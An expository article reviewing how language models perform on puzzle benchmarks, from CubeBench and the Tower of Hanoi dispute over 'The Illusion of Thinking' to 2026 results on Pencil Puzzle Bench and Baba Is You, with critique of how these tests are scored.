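*CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the 3×3×3 Rubik's cube with and without a solver. The benchmark has three tiers. In the first, the model receives the colours of all 54 stickers as text. In the second, it receives a picture of the cube unfolded flat. In the third, it is shown only one face or corner at a time and has to change its viewpoint to find the rest. Short tasks start one to four moves from solved, and long tasks start 8, 12, 16 or 20 moves away.

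Every model could write and run code, with a limit of 20 rounds and 30 minutes. GPT-5 did best on the short text tasks, with 75 per cent, but no model solved any of the long tasks. Models did solve some long tasks when given one of two kinds of solver. The standard solver required the model to convert the cube into the solver's own notation, while the "ideal" one did the conversion itself.

| GPT-5 | Short, text | Long, text | Long, unfolded picture | Long, one face at a time | Long, corner view |
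|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard solver | 95% | 95% | 70% | 95% | 0% |
| Ideal solver | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues interpret the zero scores as a fundamental failure to plan and to keep track of the cube over many moves. That may be true of models that reasoned out their moves, but GPT-5 wrote search programs, which made an average of about 86,000 moves per short task and 438,000 per long one. A simple program can try all 22,620 sequences of up to four quarter turns, but it can't try all 430 million sequences of eight turns within the limits.

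A better program could have solved the 8-move cubes by searching forwards from the scrambled cube and backwards from the solved one until the two searches met, which takes only some 10,000 positions on each side. GPT-5 therefore scored zero on these cubes because it failed to write an efficient solver in the time allowed. Both this score and its 75 per cent on short tasks are weak evidence about whether the model can picture a turning cube. A small network trained by reinforcement learning also solved 75 per cent of the short tasks, with about 5 moves each.

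The ideal solver worked out the moves, so GPT-5 only had to read the cube, pass on the colours and carry out the answer. The perfect scores on text confirm that it could do this when given the cube as text. The zeros in the corner view are more informative, because a model has to work out where each sticker is before even a perfect solver can help it.

Gao and colleagues also tried reporting progress after each move, for example as the change in the number of correct stickers. In the corner view, this raised GPT-5's success rate on short tasks from 5 to 50 per cent, but the rate on long tasks stayed at zero. A language model can use this feedback to search for moves that increase the number of correct stickers without understanding the picture.

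Anand and Shareghi's *Cube Bench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, tests smaller steps, in which a model reads one face, predicts whether a move will help, or chooses the best of four moves. Models with good one-step scores still failed over longer solutions. A constant error rate per move could explain part of this, just as a constant error rate per cell could explain lower scores on larger boards.

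### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a much broader claim from puzzle scores. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. Ordinary language models did about as well on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds collapsed to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits on how such models reason.

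The Tower of Hanoi is the best-known of the four puzzles. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. The table assumes that each move takes ten tokens and that the model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time.

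| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10 million | 0% |

Alex Lawsen soon published an objection, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. It pointed out that the longest answers could not fit into the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped on purpose and said that the pattern continues. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen later said that he had meant the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but some of its points are valid.

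The output limit explains only part of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, which is too few for 13 or more disks on the assumptions above. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the answer takes a sixth of the limit. A correct program doesn't show that a model could carry out the moves itself either, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

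The models may have failed at ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles despite knowing how to solve them. Each solution takes at least 1,023 moves and a single wrong move spoils it, so a model that gets 99.5 per cent of its moves right would solve fewer than one in a hundred. Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. This suggests that the models had difficulty following a long procedure without error, which is a narrower weakness than being unable to reason.

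Shojaee and colleagues also tested models on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In a river-crossing puzzle, several pairs, each an actor and an agent, must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. The researchers counted every answer to these unsolvable puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly replied "there is no solution" would have scored zero.

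The objection doesn't explain every failure here either. One model failed the river-crossing puzzle with only three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves, although it could write out the 31 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of river crossings in training. If so, its success on the Tower of Hanoi depended partly on memory.

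*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests. When the river crossings were limited to solvable ones, the models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks even when they could give the solution in short stages, so the output limit wasn't the only cause.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the 20-disk puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Each call to a model proposed one move from the current position, following a strategy in the prompt, and the system chose the move by a vote across several calls. The method works because no call has to remember the earlier moves and the vote removes occasional errors. The system around the model did the bookkeeping that the Apple test had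 left to the model.

These causes can all produce a final success rate of zero, but a few changes to the test can tell them apart. Counting the correct moves before the first error shows whether a model has a method. Asking for the next move from a random position tests the same thing without requiring a long answer. If the generator can produce impossible puzzles, the checker has to accept "no solution" as the right answer to them.

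### Scores from 2026

Newer benchmarks rely less on a single long answer. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) uses 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku, selected from a Japanese puzzle site. A model either gives its full solution at once or works in steps, in which case it can make moves, check the board and start again. The check reports which rule a position breaks and where, such as two shaded cells that touch. The model has no tool for running code, so it can't hand the puzzle to a solver.

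At its highest reasoning-effort setting, GPT-5.2 solved 27 per cent of the 300 puzzles in one answer. On the 84 puzzles it tried both with and without checking, checking raised its score from 20 to 56 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved none of 30 puzzles without checking and 9 with it. Some of the gain comes from the information in the checks, though they reveal less than a reward for each correct square would, because they do not flag a wrong entry until it breaks a rule.

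More reasoning before the answer also helped. GPT-5.2 solved one of the 300 puzzles without reasoning and 81 with maximum effort, which Waugh reports as an 81-fold improvement. That multiple is less precise than it sounds, because if the model had solved two puzzles without reasoning, the improvement would have been about 40-fold.

Waugh considers memorised solutions unlikely because the puzzle community shares puzzles for others to solve and regards posting the answers as bad manners. This norm is a better safeguard than a puzzle's obscurity. Models can still learn common solving techniques from the web, as human solvers do.

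The most recent results come from *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which the player pushes words to change the rules of each level. In August 2026, Migdał reported in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* that five models had solved all eight introductory levels in each of three attempts. Four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash) also solved 14 of the 15 levels in the next, harder stage, but none solved the last one, Sunken Temple.

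Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 6 of the 15 harder *Baba Is You* levels for $269, while its successor solved 14 for $56. Scores of zero from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do on puzzles of this length, although results on *Baba Is You* can't stand in for results on a Rubik's cube.

The game is popular and its solutions are easy to find online, so Migdał looked for signs that the models already knew them and found none. The models ran inside different agent programs, including the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, and Migdał notes that the choice of program affects cost and results. Each model had only one attempt at each harder level, so the difference between solving 14 levels and Grok 4.6's 13 could easily be luck.
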